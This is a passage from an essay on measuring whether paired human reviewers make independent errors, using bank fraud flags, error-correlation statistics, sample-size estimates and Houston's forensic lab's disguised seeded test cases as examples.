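The queue with look-alikes, where some wrong flags mislead most reviewers, gives a rough idea of the cost. If the bank sends only the 190 confirmed flags for open review, and the error correlation is 0.5, the second reviewer disputes about 50 of them. The bank then pays for 240 extra judgements, and both reviewers confirm 55 wrong flags. If the bank instead blinds the second reviewer and adds 190 rejected flags, there are about 90 disputes. The bank then pays for 470 extra judgements, and both reviewers confirm 32.5 wrong flags.

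If arbitrators settle the disputes correctly, blinding requires about ten extra judgements for each additional wrong flag it stops. That is little work to prevent an arrest if each judgement takes two minutes, but a lot to prevent a phone call if each takes a day. The actual extra work would be somewhat greater than ten judgements suggests, because a blind review usually takes longer than an open one.

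Blinding reviewers can also keep useful information from them. An organisation can still tell them where a possible match is without telling them the conclusion, as long as it does the same for rejected items.

### Seeded cases in a working laboratory

Any of these steps may fail in a particular office, so the office needs to test whether they work, preferably without its staff recognising the test. In a 1977 study that Hundl and colleagues cite, laboratories made more errors of both kinds on samples disguised as routine work than on samples they knew were tests.

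Houston's forensic laboratory has used disguised tests, or seeded cases, since 2015. Its quality division invents a name, a date of birth and an offence, prepares the evidence and submits it through the police property room like any other item. The laboratory aims for about one case in twenty to be a test. By the end of 2018, it had submitted 973 cases, including 41 blind verifications, and completed 901. All the results were satisfactory, and analysts recognised 51 cases as tests.

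Analysts recognised the tests for reasons the designers hadn't expected. The handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would hold it. One examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that it was a test, although she had never examined that gun. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and fines them a dollar for a wrong guess. This produces useful feedback but gives analysts a reason to look for tests. If they take more care with cases they suspect, the test results will look better than those of their ordinary work.

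The materials can be cheap. In 2018 the laboratory spent $20 on supplies for seeded fingerprint cases and nothing on firearms, though it spent almost $29,000 on blood samples for toxicology. Staff time is the larger cost. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time people.

One seeded drug case accidentally tested a double check. The form had a box ticked for fingerprint processing. A supervisor was supposed to notice the tick, and the analyst was supposed to verify this before starting work, but both missed it. The laboratory responded by adding a third check, by the technicians who deliver the evidence. That might help, but if the box was hard to see, a third person could easily miss it too, and a larger box would have been a better remedy.

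We can learn almost nothing about independence from a record of 901 satisfactory results, because there were hardly any mistakes for a second reviewer to repeat. Some of the standards were also lenient. If the computer search left the right person off its candidate list, the fingerprint comparison still counted as satisfactory, which is fair to the examiner but doesn't test the examiner's judgement. Scurich and Albright complain that easy items on declared tests can't separate good examiners from poor ones. For the same reason, such items can't separate independent pairs of reviewers from dependent ones. An organisation that wants to measure shared errors needs seeds that resemble the look-alikes in its real queue and appear in about the same proportion.

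### Measuring independence

Suppose a bank seeds 200 wrong flags. The first reviewer confirms 20, the second confirms 24, and 10 are confirmed by both. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to share 2.4. The formula for unequal error rates gives an error correlation ρ of 0.39, and the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's errors.

Ghanem proposes a simpler measure for software, the number of shared failures divided by the number expected from independence. Here it is 10 / 2.4, or about 4.2, where 1 means independence. Ghanem also calls this ratio ρ, so the two are easy to confuse. The ratio is easy to explain to a manager, but its maximum depends on the error rates, so it is a poor way to compare pairs whose error rates differ. Two reviewers who always make the same errors score 10 if they err on 10% of flags and 100 if they err on 1%.

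Twenty errors are too few for a firm conclusion with either measure. The true share of errors that the second reviewer repeats could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

A single value of ρ also doesn't show why the reviewers share errors. To find out, the organisation can vary one condition at random and compare the results.

| What the organisation varies | Cause that it tests |
|---|---|
| Whether the second reviewer sees the first decision | Copying |
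| Whether both reviewers see the score or only one does | Deference to the same machine |
| Whether a flag gets one reviewer or two, with reviewers told which | Social loafing |

The last comparison should measure each person's error rate, because loafing can raise it without changing ρ. When reviewers see neither the score nor each other's decisions, and believe nobody else will review the flag, the errors they still share come mostly from cases that are hard for all of them or from training they have in common.

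Testing for copying is the easiest first step because it doesn't require known answers. The organisation randomly assigns ordinary flags to blind or open review and counts disagreements in each group. It needs about 31 flags per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in Dutch firearms casework (42.3% blind and 12.5% open) at the 5% significance level. For a gap like the one in English breast screening (38.6% and 33.0%), it needs about 1,150 per group.

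The English figures count only cases that the first reader wanted to recall, so the comparable number for a bank is 1,150 confirmed flags in each group. If first reviewers confirm 190 of every 1,100 flags, the bank needs a queue of about 13,300 flags for both groups. A small office that tests 31 flags per group and finds no difference has therefore ruled out only a very large effect. It should also randomise flags rather than reviewers, so that each reviewer works under both conditions. Otherwise, one unusually agreeable reviewer in the open group could produce the whole difference.

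This test shows whether knowing the first decision changes the second, but not whether it improves it. To measure improvement, the organisation needs seeds with known answers, and many more of them. Suppose open reviewers repeat 55% of the first reviewer's errors and blinded reviewers repeat 32.5%, as in the queue with look-alikes. Detecting that difference requires about 72 first-reviewer errors in each group. If first reviewers err on one wrong flag in ten, the organisation has to seed 1,440 wrong flags. At Houston's rate of one seed in twenty cases, that requires a queue of 28,800 cases.

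A large bank could manage this, but most laboratories could not. They could instead reuse past flags that a reviewer got wrong and somebody later corrected. Each seed then starts with an error by the first reviewer, and 144 seeds are enough. The open group sees the original wrong decision, the blind group doesn't, and nobody has to invent a mistake. The sample will contain too many errors of the kind that get discovered, but it is probably the best a small organisation can do.

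### When disagreement is only noise

More disagreement doesn't always mean better review. Two reviewers who toss coins disagree on half of all flags, more than the Dutch examiners did under blinding, and their errors are independent, with a ρ of zero. Together they would still confirm 250 of 1,000 wrong flags and drop 75 of 100 right ones. An organisation that judges reviewers by ρ or by disagreement should therefore always check how often each of them is right as well.

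Real reviewers do better than coin flips, but they can be inconsistent, as the fingerprint examiners were when they unknowingly judged the same pairs twice. An organisation can measure this by giving reviewers some of their old flags again. If reviewers disagree with themselves on 15% of flags and with their colleagues on 18%, most of the disagreement comes from inconsistency. Pairing people with different backgrounds won't change much in that case, but clearer criteria or a better image might.

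Some disagreement comes from different thresholds. Two reviewers may see the same resemblance between two faces, but one calls it a match while the other wants stronger evidence. Scurich and Albright recommend collecting a confidence rating with every judgement, which helps distinguish different thresholds from differences in what reviewers see. If one reviewer is 55% sure of a match and the other 45%, they hardly disagree, even though the case goes to arbitration.

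For some questions, a single expert's answer may be too unreliable to serve as the truth. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues had ten people with clinical backgrounds rate how harmful an AI's decisions could be. Three of the ten scored each decision in the sample without seeing one another's ratings, and three senior physicians settled those with high disagreement. The panel's answer is more stable than one expert's, but it is still an opinion. An organisation that seeds such cases would be measuring how well its reviewers match the panel, and would miss any errors that its reviewers and the panel share.

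Arbitration needs testing for the same reason. The organisation can take the seeded flags on which two reviewers disagreed and count how many the arbitrator settled correctly. If about half of the seeded flags are correct and the arbitrator settles only half of the disputes correctly, the extra disagreements that blinding produces are being settled no better than by guessing.
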